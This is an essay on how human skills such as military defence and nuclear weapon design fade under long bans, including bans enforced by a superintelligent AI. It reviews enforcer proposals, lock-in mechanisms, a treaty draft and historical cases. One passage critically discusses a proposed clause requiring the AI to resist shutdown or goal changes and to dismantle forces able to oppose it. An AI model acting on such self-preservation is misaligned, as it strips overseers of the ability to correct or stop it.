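# Preserving Dormant Human Capacities under Long-Running AI-Enforced Prohibitions

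## What it means for a human capacity to go dormant under a ban

A dormant capacity is an ability that a society no longer exercises but could, in principle, use again. Abilities usually lapse because something cheaper or better replaces them. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would add another cause, the AI-enforced prohibition. This is a ban upheld by an AI system, called the enforcer, that detects and stops almost every attempt to break it. In most versions the enforcer would be a superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. No such ban exists yet. If one lasted for decades, people would stop practising whatever it forbade, and much of what they knew about it could disappear.

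Suppose an enforcer has kept the peace for eighty years, roughly as *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes. Nobody alive has planned the defence of a territory, supplied a division in the field or run a munitions factory. Then a network of self-replicating mining machines that a bankrupt company left running begins to spread over inhabited land. No state sent the machines and no person directs them, so they fit none of the enforcer's definitions of aggression. They are an unforeseen threat, meaning a danger that the designers of the prohibition did not anticipate and wrote no exception for.

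Suppose too that governments agree within a week to let people defend themselves, and that the enforcer stands aside. The remaining questions are whether people still can, how long they would need to relearn how, and whether they would have been wiser to keep the ability alive throughout the ban. It is not obvious that they would have been, because a general staff able to confront the machines in year eighty could also have restarted war in year thirty.

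### Five things that can lapse

Military defence has several components, which do not decay together. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) uses a sociological account that divides a technical system into materials, competencies and meanings, to which Ritchie adds institutions. In this account, when the links between these elements break, some elements vanish, some pass into other systems, and some lie dormant until somebody reconnects them. Grouping the components by how they lapse gives a slightly different list: individual skill, tacit knowledge, institutions, equipment with its supply chains, and written records.

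Individual skill fades fastest. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on procedures with a physical component, estimates that people lose half of what they gained from training in accuracy after about six and a half months without use, and half of what they gained in speed after about thirteen months. These figures are only a rough guide to planning a campaign, which has hardly any physical component. This loss may be the least troubling of the five, because someone whose skill has faded can take a refresher course as long as someone else can still teach it.

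Teaching depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and that documents do not fully capture. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, in a chapter written with Graham Spinardi, gives the stock example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do, hardly anyone can put into words, and children learn by trying. This kind of knowledge lapses when its last holders die or retire without successors, which takes generations. Nobody can recover it by copying instructions, because no full set exists. Modern archaeologists believe they have relearned how Stone Age people chipped flint, but they cannot be sure the skill is the same. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that after a gap of perhaps two generations, even nuclear weapons would need something like reinvention.

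Institutions, meaning training pipelines, command structures and professional communities, can lapse while every skilled person is still alive. Ritchie's account of the American nuclear weapons establishment in the 1990s illustrates this. The weapons and the experts remained, but after the Cold War ended, senior officials lost interest, a nuclear career became a poor choice for an ambitious officer, and the Pentagon let its main advisory post on nuclear weapons decline and then abolished it. This decline took only a few budget rounds. Rebuilding takes longer than dismantling, because recruits need years of small jobs before they can be trusted with large ones.

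Equipment is unusual in that it can fail for reasons unrelated to disuse. A machine in a dry warehouse may last for decades while the firms that made its parts close or move on to other products. The United States had this problem with the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 created a sudden demand for it. The Pentagon had not bought one in about eighteen years, and the chief executive of Raytheon, its manufacturer, told investors that some components were no longer on the market, as Breaking Defense (2022) reported. Engineers had to redesign circuit cards even though the weapon's drawings were complete.

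The Stinger missile's drawings dated from the Carter administration and had survived intact, but they were not enough to restart production. According to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023), the company brought back retired engineers in their seventies to show new staff how to build the missile, and pulled old test equipment out of storage. The certification system was still fully working, and it slowed things down. Automating the work would have meant redesigning the missile's seeker and putting the weapon through a long certification process, so workers kept fitting the nose cone by hand, as their predecessors had four decades earlier.

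Records last longest. MacKenzie and Spinardi even hold that explicit knowledge, once widely stored, cannot be lost short of a social catastrophe. But people do lose the ability to make sense of it. Agencies that bury radioactive waste have thought harder about this problem than almost anyone, because they need to inform people many generations from now. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of RK&M Across Generations* (2019), the product of a seven-year project, concludes that records, knowledge and memory (RK&M) have to be preserved together. A message is of little use unless later readers can interpret it and have some reason to believe it. An eighty-year-old manual on air defence would be legible, but its readers might not know which steps mattered.

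### Rebuilding time

How much any of this matters depends on rebuilding time, the time between deciding to restore a lapsed capacity and being able to use it. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling considered this in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), when he asked what it means for a country to "have" the bomb. He said that Switzerland does not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. On his account, it is useful to describe a capability as a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and by when. The United States needed about five years to build its first two. He guessed that India, which had already made some, might need a few weeks or less.

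Restarting Stinger production was expected to take about thirty months before new missiles left the line, even with retirees' help. After twenty years of idleness, the people who could teach the work were in their seventies, and after eighty years none would have been left. The United States could also manage the wait to some extent because it had old missiles in storage, nearly 2,000 of which it sent to Ukraine. A ban on weapons would normally remove the stockpile along with the factory.

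Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people have stopped making or using a technology but everything around it is still in place, so going back can be straightforward. In strong decline, the materials have been destroyed or the people who understood them are gone, and only disconnected pieces remain. A dormant capacity can sit anywhere between the two, and it tends to drift towards strong decline without anyone deciding that it should. Ritchie thinks a state determined to rebuild nuclear weapons regardless of time and cost could probably do it even after strong decline, but the people facing the mining machines have limited time.

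### Prohibition and delegation

Most current writing about lost human ability concerns delegation, where people hand a task to a machine. The loss is usually called deskilling, which means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine or a rule has removed the practice that sustains it. According to *AI Debris* (2026), when an organisation later withdraws the machine, managers expect the old abilities to return but may instead find too few skilled staff, missing tacit knowledge and people who no longer trust their own judgment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that the narrow, repetitive tasks AI is likely to take over first are the ones on which novices used to learn the trade.

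When a task is delegated to software, it still gets done. If software reads a hospital's scans, the hospital still buys scanners, manufacturers still improve them, results still come in every day, and a doctor who wants to relearn the skill can observe a working practice. Under prohibition, neither people nor software perform the task. Suppliers lose their customers, records stop at the date of the ban, and there are no new results to correct mistaken beliefs about how to do the task. Studies of doctors or pilots who work alongside automation therefore provide some evidence about individual skill, but they are probably too optimistic as a guide to what a ban would do to supply chains or professions.

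The distinction between banning a practice and delegating it is not perfectly sharp, because enforcing a ban is itself a practice. Under the night-watchman proposal, the ASI first warns a would-be invader and, if the warning fails, destroys the invader's weapons without injuring anyone. Standing ready to do this is a kind of defence. In this imagined case, then, war is banned but defence is partly delegated to the ASI, which keeps some military knowledge in use while humans no longer practise military logistics, command and training.

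### Leaky bans and reliable ones

Switzerland banned absinthe from 1910 to 2005, amid a popular belief that the drink drove people mad. The craft survived intact because distillers in the Val-de-Travers, the valley where Swiss absinthe began, kept working in secret. They hid their stills in cellars, although distilling gives off a strong and distinctive smell, as About Switzerland's *Absinthe Swiss Local Product Leaves Behind Its Shady Past* notes. One distiller quoted in Swissinfo's *Absinthe* remembers his father's still, a converted pressure cooker cooled in the bathtub, and says there were over a hundred clandestine distilleries. Almost nothing had to be rebuilt when the ban ended. Producers made nearly 130,000 litres in the first legal year, and most of the eight licences went to former bootleggers, according to Swissinfo's *Absinthe bootleggers refuse to go straight*.

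Across the border, the French obeyed their own ban. National Geographic suggests that without the Swiss bootleggers, the recipes and methods could easily have been lost. That is a guess, and it may overstate the risk, since distillers of other spirits kept working and would have had to relearn only part of the craft. Still, people who break a ban successfully practice the craft each time, and often teach it to an apprentice. If an enforcer could find a still by its smell on the first morning, there would be no practiced bootleggers left to license when the ban ended.

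The skills that survive a reliable ban are mostly those people still use in activities it permits. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that some of the tacit knowledge a bomb-maker needs could come from civilian nuclear power or non-nuclear weapons work. By the same reasoning, a society that had given up war might keep many of its military logistics skills through disaster relief, but very few of its other military skills. A narrow ban permits more of these related activities than a broad one.

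### Four answers

One answer to the imagined case is that the loss is a hazard somebody should guard against. *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that people lose proficiency in what they delegate to AI while AI develops abilities beyond any human expert, and that together these trends could leave a society unable to keep control of its own critical systems. The paper proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve as a direction for research. Reserve capacity here means people, training, equipment and records that a society deliberately keeps ready for a task it does not normally perform. The paper is about delegation, but its reasoning also applies to bans, where the decay is likely to go further.

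Ritchie, by contrast, sees the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of how disarmament becomes hard to reverse, and so as part of what a disarmer should want. The worry behind this view is breakout, which means using a retained capability to violate the prohibition faster than others can respond. Schelling argued that if every former nuclear power kept plans to rebuild, each would also keep plans to strike the others' facilities first, every crisis would become a nuclear crisis, and the result would be "a nervous world". He meant this as an argument against abolishing nuclear weapons, since he thought that no country would really give up the means of rebuilding them. He was also describing a world with no authority above the states. A dependable enforcer would make breakout much less frightening and so weaken the case for letting the knowledge erode, but its dependability is also what makes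 the loss so thorough.

AI may well be able to store the knowledge that people lose under a ban, but that does not make the loss harmless. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could preserve information and even whole minds for millions of years, with digital error correction and copies in many places. The paper focuses on preserving goals (enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction is one of its examples), but the same storage would hold a staff officer's expertise. People would still depend on the AI being willing and permitted to share the knowledge, and they would have to judge its advice in a field where none of them has any experience. If the unforeseen threat is a fault in the AI that enforces the ban, the archive may fail too.

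The remaining way to limit the problem is to make the ban temporary or revisable. The night-watchman proposal includes a procedure for amending the ASI's duties or retiring it, which would require a consensus of the major powers. The procedure is meant to avoid lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. It preserves the legal option to lift the ban, but it does not by itself preserve the ability, which decays regardless. Ten years into a ban, most of the old practitioners would still be alive and able to teach. After eighty years, even a unanimous vote by the major powers to restore an army would not be enough to produce one.

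### What to ask of each case

With no AI-enforced prohibition to examine, the evidence has to come from older bans, lapsed industries and automated workplaces. They differ enormously, and the same six questions need to be put to each:

1. How reliable was the ban? Secret practice can make a capacity look hardier than it is.
2. What lapsed, and how fast? The answer should be separate for skill, tacit knowledge, institutions, equipment and records.
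3. What did people keep, whether on purpose or by luck?
4. What surprise came? If none did, the case can show decay but not that the decay mattered.
5. How did people restore the capacity, and did they manage it in the time they had?
6. Did keeping the capacity weaken the ban?

The Stinger is a useful example in every respect except the ban, since nobody had forbidden it. Absinthe is an awkward example, particularly for the last question, because people in the Val-de-Travers kept the skill alive by breaking the law. A deliberate reserve would have to preserve a skill legally.

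## Proposals for an AI that enforces bans

The wording of a ban and who can change it determine whether anyone could legally keep a banned skill in reserve. Several writers have worked out what an AI-enforced prohibition might contain, but they focus mostly on keeping the ban effective and say much less about what people would forget while it was in force.

### The night watchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* contains the fullest description of an enforcer. An AI alignment researcher wrote it after a week's visit to Forethought, a research group that does not endorse it. The name comes from the night-watchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. This is a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and keeps a monopoly on force so that it can go on protecting them. The author wants an ASI to do the same job between countries.

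The proposal is meant for a situation in which the United States and China are racing to build the first superintelligence (ASI), AI will go from assistant to ASI within a year or two, and researchers have largely solved alignment. War looks possible in this situation because a government that is falling behind may prefer it to living under a rival's ASI. Under the proposal, the two powers would instead agree on a written list of duties, train an ASI to carry them out, and make the training transparent enough that each can check for back doors.

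The ASI's main duty would be to prevent invasions and catastrophes such as genocide or the release of an engineered virus, leaving murders and other local crimes to national authorities. It would also have to stop anyone from building a comparably powerful ASI with different aims, by blocking the training run or auditing the new system. The night watchman would keep improving itself so that this limit on everyone else's AI would not stay fixed forever. As it became stronger, it could safely allow more powerful systems.

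The ASI would also block early claims to space. If Singapore bought the rights to a large part of the reachable universe and sent probes to settle it, the ASI would stop the probes. The proposal compares such a deal to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other powers Canada in exchange for the rest of the galaxy. Those powers would have had no idea how much they were giving up, and no right to give it up on behalf of later generations.

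The ASI would bluntly warn a would-be invader. In the author's example, Russia is preparing to invade Poland, and the ASI tells it, "You won't succeed, because I'm way more powerful than you." The author expects a rational government to back off then, before the ASI has to destroy any weapons. Real negotiations might produce exceptions. The author reluctantly allows that China might refuse to sign without one for Taiwan.

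The proposal does not require Russia or Poland to disband its army. The author never discusses military skill, but it would probably fade anyway, because few finance ministries would keep funding forces that could never win a war and would never have to fight one. On this reading, a country could still keep a staff college open as a precaution.

The self-preservation clause makes that less certain. It requires the ASI to prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders agreed in advance, and to stop any action that would take away its ability to protect the world. A staff college would hardly threaten the ASI. But if the ASI went wrong, people would most want a force strong enough to act against it, and on a plain reading the clause would require the ASI to dismantle any such force.

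The proposal is designed to keep political options open. The rules for amending or retiring the ASI would not name the major powers that have to agree, since the United States and China may not matter much in a hundred years. Where the rules are ambiguous, a court-like body could decide, or the ASI could simulate a panel of people and follow its verdict. The arrangement is meant as a transition, perhaps to a world government. The proposal also includes a weaker night watchman that would rely on diplomacy and never shoot down a missile. Countries would then have to keep their armies in working order, which would leave much less human capacity dormant.

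### Why rivals might agree to one

Governments have wanted peace before without giving anyone the power to impose it, so the proposal needs some reason to expect that they would do so now. The usual answer starts from the fact that war is destructive, so even a country that is sure to win would do better with a settlement that reflected its advantage. Political scientists such as James Fearon have explained that rivals fight anyway because they hide what they know about their own strength and cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. A country that disarms has only its neighbour's word to protect it. A rising power cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises once it is stronger, so a declining power may choose to fight while it still can, a pattern often called the Thucydides trap.

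Inside a country, courts and police make promises credible. No institution has ever played that role for the great powers. An AI might be able to, if it could examine each side's secrets without leaking them and if both sides could verify that it would follow the agreed rules. AIs working for each government could negotiate the terms, then train an enforcer together or hold it in joint custody. *AGI and Lock-in* includes a short version of this argument, in which groups with different values design an AI around a compromise and give the AI the military means to enforce it.

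Other proposals have no single enforcer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes two countries that align all their military and police AIs with a treaty and inspect each other's systems to confirm this. Under the even milder proposal in *Treaty-Following AI*, each government's AI agents would obey all its orders except those that breach a designated treaty.

Verification is the weak point of these proposals. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by inspecting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One side could sabotage a jointly trained system, and any tool that checks for sabotage needs checking too. But the parties need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative, and they may not need much if the alternative is that a rival outguns them within months. Rising stakes could also frighten some government into attacking before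 a deal was ready, and nobody has shown whether the attack or the deal would come first.

If the argument works, old abilities will be harder to preserve. The parties solve their commitment problem by giving up the means to fight, so each has reason to distrust a partner that keeps some. They may also prefer to settle matters permanently, so that small agreements grow into comprehensive ones. Treaty-following agents would increase this distrust. If most of a country's forces were AIs that refused to break the treaty, only its human soldiers could break it, and a programme to keep them in practice would look like preparation for doing so.

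### How an enforcer could last

Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution made of AI could avoid all three. In a Forethought essay's summary of the mechanism, a dominant power aligns an AGI with a written constitution, gives it the means to enforce that constitution, and stores copies of its weights in several places. It then periodically reloads the original to check that the working systems still hold to their goals. The essay compares this to a Supreme Court that could bring back Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

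The institution would reduce random errors by running each step of a computation on several machines and taking the majority answer. If each machine makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred, using three machines cuts the error rate to about three in ten thousand, and using five cuts it to about one in a hundred thousand. Because the rate falls exponentially as machines are added, a computation of *w* steps needs only about *w* log *w* steps when protected this way. This assumes that the machines fail independently, but a meteorite could destroy every machine in a building, so the institution would also keep everything it needed at many sites around the world.

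Error correction protects stored data, but an enforcer also has to learn, and learning might shift its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several remedies. The institution could often reset routine systems to a state it has already tested. For a hard or novel decision, it could start several copies of the original, brief each one differently, and have them debate it. Systems that have learned little could supervise those that have learned a lot, and votes among many systems would cancel out random drift. An institution still worried about drift could refuse to consider certain arguments, or even halt technological progress.

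An enforcer that consults a preserved mind reset to its original state is better placed to handle an unforeseen threat than one that applies a fixed text, because the mind can consider new facts and judge what its makers would have wanted. But the mind would judge an emergency in year eighty by its original priorities, and the more thoroughly the institution guards against drift, the less it can learn from the intervening years.

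The mechanism would involve almost no people. AI systems would produce the energy, run the administration and command the weapons, so no strike or general loss of human competence could stop the institution from working. The proposal presents this as a source of stability, but it also removes a warning sign. When a human institution loses its skilled people, its work suffers and somebody notices, whereas this enforcer could run smoothly for centuries while every related human ability disappeared.

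A time limit on the ban might not help much, because whoever controlled the enforcer would have years to arrange an extension before its term ran out. Forethought calls this kind of process "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty.

*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges limits to the case for durability. The main one is that the enforcer could meet an alien civilisation that is already more powerful. The paper estimates that such a meeting is probably billions of years away, so it is unlikely to disrupt enforcement in the next few million. Usable resources will also run out eventually. The paper cannot rule out every source of drift, and its main uncertainty about keeping control is cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised. It also assumes that alignment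 is solved. Its most confident claim is that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, partly because a civilisation willing to stagnate could achieve it.

### A ban that states would enforce

A long ban does not have to rely on an AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would stop anyone from building ASI, possibly for decades. The institute published the draft in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty through inspectors and intelligence agencies, with sanctions, sabotage and military strikes in reserve.

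The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs. These are its starting limits:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training run | above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
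| Owning AI chips | more than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Chips must sit in a monitored facility |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone cheating with that many unmonitored chips would make slow progress. The ban on new training would have covered some models that already existed in 2025, a deliberate margin for later improvements in method.

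The treaty also restricts research because of those improvements. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, ten years of unrestricted research would cut it by a factor of about 59,000, and a dangerous training run would then fit on hardware that nobody monitors.

The draft therefore restricts work on more capable or more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across scattered computers, chip fabrication and chip design. A technical body classifies this work as either "controlled" research, which may continue under observation, or "banned" research. Governments must not support banned research in any way, such as by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. They also agree to interviews with people who used to work in the field and to monitoring of where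 those people work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. A parallel version of *Article VIII* is broader and restricts research into any kind of AI beyond machine learning.

The treaty uses the loss of knowledge as one of its instruments, whereas under the night watchman military knowledge would fade as a side effect of peace. A ban on teaching directly targets tacit knowledge, and the closest real comparison is the fate of weapons knowledge after nuclear testing stopped. Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan, including lost benefits from AI, costs to industry and some risk of authoritarian abuse, but do not include the possibility that people might forget how to do the research.

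They treat rebuilding time as a safety margin. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to catch up, which would give others time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and they believe inspectors can monitor it, but their draft suppresses the expertise.

Restrictions on research could make the ban harder to end. The proposal would lift the ban once there is a strong alignment field with a record of solved problems over several years, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a monitored global project to build ASI carefully. Meeting these conditions takes people who understand how to train advanced AI. Controlled research, smaller training runs and daily use of old models would preserve part of that understanding. But the larger permitted runs could use only methods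 on an approved list, so researchers might spend decades practising techniques from the year the treaty began.

Tracking researchers could help preserve expertise, though the paper does not suggest using it this way. The paper cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A government that already knows who its former specialists are, and pays some of them, has the beginnings of a reserve of experts.

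The United States and China could change the treaty by agreeing between themselves, which is easier than assembling every major power. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change thresholds or research categories for thirty days. Review conferences would meet every three years. The treaty would have no end date, but a country could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The other countries would still be allowed to attack it if it then worked towards ASI.

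### When people's own abilities would still matter

The proposals and their stated limits point to four situations in which human skills would matter even if the enforcer is far more capable than any person: the enforcer fails or is misaligned, its rules forbid the response that people need, people want to leave the arrangement, or an outsider turns out to be stronger than the enforcer. The case for keeping those skills is better in some of these situations than in others.

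The enforcer could stop working or turn hostile, and the two failures would require different skills. If it stopped working, countries would have to deter one another and hunt for bioterrorists again at short notice, with nobody who had ever done either, so retained skills would be very valuable. If it turned hostile, an army would be of little use against a system that can destroy an invader's weapons at will. Countries would instead need people who know how to inspect, contain and replace an AI, and some of that knowledge overlaps with the research that the 2025 draft restricts.

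An enforcer can also follow its rules exactly and still leave people exposed, as with the runaway mining machines that no definition of aggression covers. The major powers could amend the ASI's duties to let it deal with the machines, probably much faster than people could, which is a good argument against keeping an army in reserve. However, governments might well prefer to let the inhabitants defend themselves, because giving an ASI new permission to use force inside national borders is a serious and possibly irreversible step. They would have that choice only if the inhabitants were still able to defend themselves.

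People might want to leave the arrangement even without an emergency. A commenter on the night-watchman post points out that the terms of any exit depend on each party's BATNA, its best alternative to a negotiated agreement. War is currently the last resort in every negotiation between states. Banning it changes everyone's fallback at once, so what replaces it matters a great deal. On Earth the new fallback could be existing property rights without war, but space has no obvious fallback because nobody owns anything there yet. A power that expected to do worse under the new fallback might refuse the night watchman from the start.

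If the major powers agreed to retire the ASI that enforces a ban on war, war would become possible again on the day it shut down. A country that still had trained officers and a working arms industry would have an advantage in negotiations, so countries that were behind might block retirement until they caught up. Each government would also have a reason to keep more military skill than it admitted to, which would make others worry about breakout. A legal reserve would be less destabilising if every party kept a similar one and could see the others'.

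Human soldiers would add almost nothing against aliens strong enough to defeat a superintelligence, and such a meeting is probably billions of years away. When states enforce a ban, the outsiders are much closer. Scher and colleagues worry about countries that never sign and about secret projects inside countries that do. If such a project succeeded, member countries would face an ASI after years of suppressing their own expertise. Scher and colleagues would answer that no amount of expertise makes it safe to race towards ASI, since whoever builds it first endangers everyone. That is a strong argument against building a rival system, but a weaker one against keeping people who could recognise what the outsider had built and find its weak points.

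### A restriction already in place

The closest thing to such a ban today concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secure. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. Both have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods either.

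This is only a partial form of the bans in the proposals. The companies control only their own models, so a mathematician working by hand or with a rival's AI can still look for the same weaknesses. Still, AI systems that decline to help with a category of work could weaken human skill in it, particularly if people have come to depend on those systems to do the work. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

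Attack and defence are also hard to separate in this field. The companies say they test what their models can break because a cryptographic system earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it. If fewer people can make a serious attempt, survival is weaker evidence that the system is secure. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This is another case of the stronger outsider problem, and the outsider may be only months behind.

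In this case, a remedy already existed. Cryptographers had spent years developing the post-quantum standards, a set of replacement methods built on different mathematics, to protect against a different threat, quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect these standards, and both companies now plan to move their own systems to them by the middle of 2027.

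## Nuclear weapon design since explosive testing stopped

In the autumn of 1992 the US Congress cut off funding for underground nuclear tests. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reports that work stopped so abruptly that half-finished experiments were left hanging above the Nevada desert. The weapons stayed in service and the laboratories stayed open, but designers could no longer check their work by exploding a weapon.

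The testing ban is much narrower than the bans in the AI proposals, and the United States imposed it on itself. It is still an unusually good case to study because the people it affected worried about forgetting from the start and had billions of dollars a year to spend on preventing it.

### Why weapons might be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that only part of the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons was already out. Fifty years of official histories, leaks and ordinary physics publishing had made much of the written knowledge impossible to withdraw. But designers also seemed to need judgement, which they acquired over years of working beside senior colleagues and watching their predictions succeed or fail in tests. Strategists usually hold that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons because the knowledge is already out, and they would be right if designers needed only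 the written knowledge.

MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore expected that after a gap of about two generations, with nobody teaching successors, making the weapon again would require something like reinvention. A later government would have the diagrams and know that the weapon was possible, but the people who had the necessary judgement would be dead. By "uninvention" they meant only this loss of judgement. They took no position on whether so long a halt was likely or desirable.

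The argument would have surprised many of the physicists who began the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb. They expected the hard part to be producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi in The Independent, Edward Teller remembered his colleague Eugene Wigner advising him not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the weapon would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

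### What the tests taught

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories to find out what designers knew that the documents did not contain. Designers predicted how a weapon would behave using large computer programs they called codes. One interviewee estimated that the codes accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes for only half. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured force of the explosion came within 25 percent of it, and sometimes nobody could explain why a code had given the right answer.

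Testing corrected the codes and showed which designers had good judgement. New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Interviewees estimated that there were between fifty and seventy good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about eighty around 1976.

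The factories depended on the same few designers. Parts arrived with small nicks and scratches, and discarding or fully testing them all would have cost too much, so the factories asked the designers which flaws mattered. In the late 1980s, the Livermore laboratory answered 150 to 200 of these questions a month for each weapon system.

Many laboratory staff opposed a test ban, and the need for judgement was their best argument against one, so these interviewees had a motive to stress it. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. Neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have preferred to think that software was enough. A more serious limitation is that most interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. Cruder weapons have a wider margin, so the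 interviews are weaker evidence about what a country would need to make one.

The laboratories had already been through one pause, a voluntary moratorium that the United States observed for three years from 1958. Some senior people left during that time, and the younger ones came to rely on their calculations. Designers grew more confident because nothing was contradicting them. "People start[ed] to believe the codes are absolutely true," one interviewee recalled. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which raised doubts about much of the stockpile.

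### Copying someone else's bomb

If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been quicker than the first. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for each of them:

| Country | Start | First explosion | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy |
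| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known contact with earlier designers |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but little about design |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear |

The Soviet Union comes closest to a clean experiment. Its scientists had a diagram and description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had helped design it, and they decided to copy it because that seemed safer than using their own design. They still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. When the project's leader asked for seventy people to staff his design centre, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number.

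Britain had Fuchs himself and others who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would spare them most of the work. A 1944 plan had envisaged fewer than 400 staff for all atomic energy research. By early 1952 the work employed more than 5,000 people, over 1,000 of them on the weapon alone, and the British had changed the design they set out to copy. American officials believed that Pakistan later received a complete, proven design from China but still took several years to master it.

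These dates cannot show how long design alone would have taken, because each country also had to produce its own fissile material, usually a far larger job than designing the weapon, and the countries differed in money, urgency and industrial strength. The first test of every foreign programme also seems to have worked, which suggests that the craft is not so hard to learn from a distance. Of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, three made the step faster than it had, so tacit knowledge may matter most at the start.

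A government also cannot solve the problem with money alone. Iraq began its programme in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, a thorough search of the published literature and a great deal of imported equipment. It still had no weapon by 1991, and outsiders identified a shortage of skilled people as its main weakness. But Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq onto a harder route to fissile material, so this case does not isolate the effect of skill either.

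In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal in 2013, Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a determined programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. This conclusion fits the evidence better than "uninvention" does. The obstacle can also shrink over time, because manufacturers build skills into machines. Early users of PCR, a method for copying DNA, depended on one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and learn to operate it. A society that lost its weapon designers might therefore find some of their work easier to redo a century later, provided that other industries had kept making the instruments.

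### Stewardship in place of testing

Most of the United States' work on nuclear weapons after 1992 was meant to stop this decay. Under the stockpile stewardship programme, the laboratories use basic physics, supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to try to predict how weapons will behave. Every year they must certify that the ageing weapons still work. By the time of *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, the programme cost several billion dollars a year.

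The government also tried to keep the option of testing. A 1993 presidential directive requires the weapons agency to be able to conduct an underground test within about two to three years of an order. Very few prohibitions have an official deadline like this for rebuilding a lapsed practice. It is hard to know whether the staff could meet it. One senior engineer at Los Alamos told the anthropologist that younger colleagues who had never worked at the Nevada site might be unable to carry out a test.

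Maintaining old warheads does not teach anyone to design new ones. Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in 2015 to fill this gap. Staff practise every stage from concept through design and engineering to prototypes, and nothing they make has to enter the stockpile. The program is about as close as any government has come to keeping a standing reserve of a skill it does not otherwise use. But trainees cannot learn from explosive tests of their designs, as their predecessors did, so their teachers must judge the work by calculation, partial experiments and memory.

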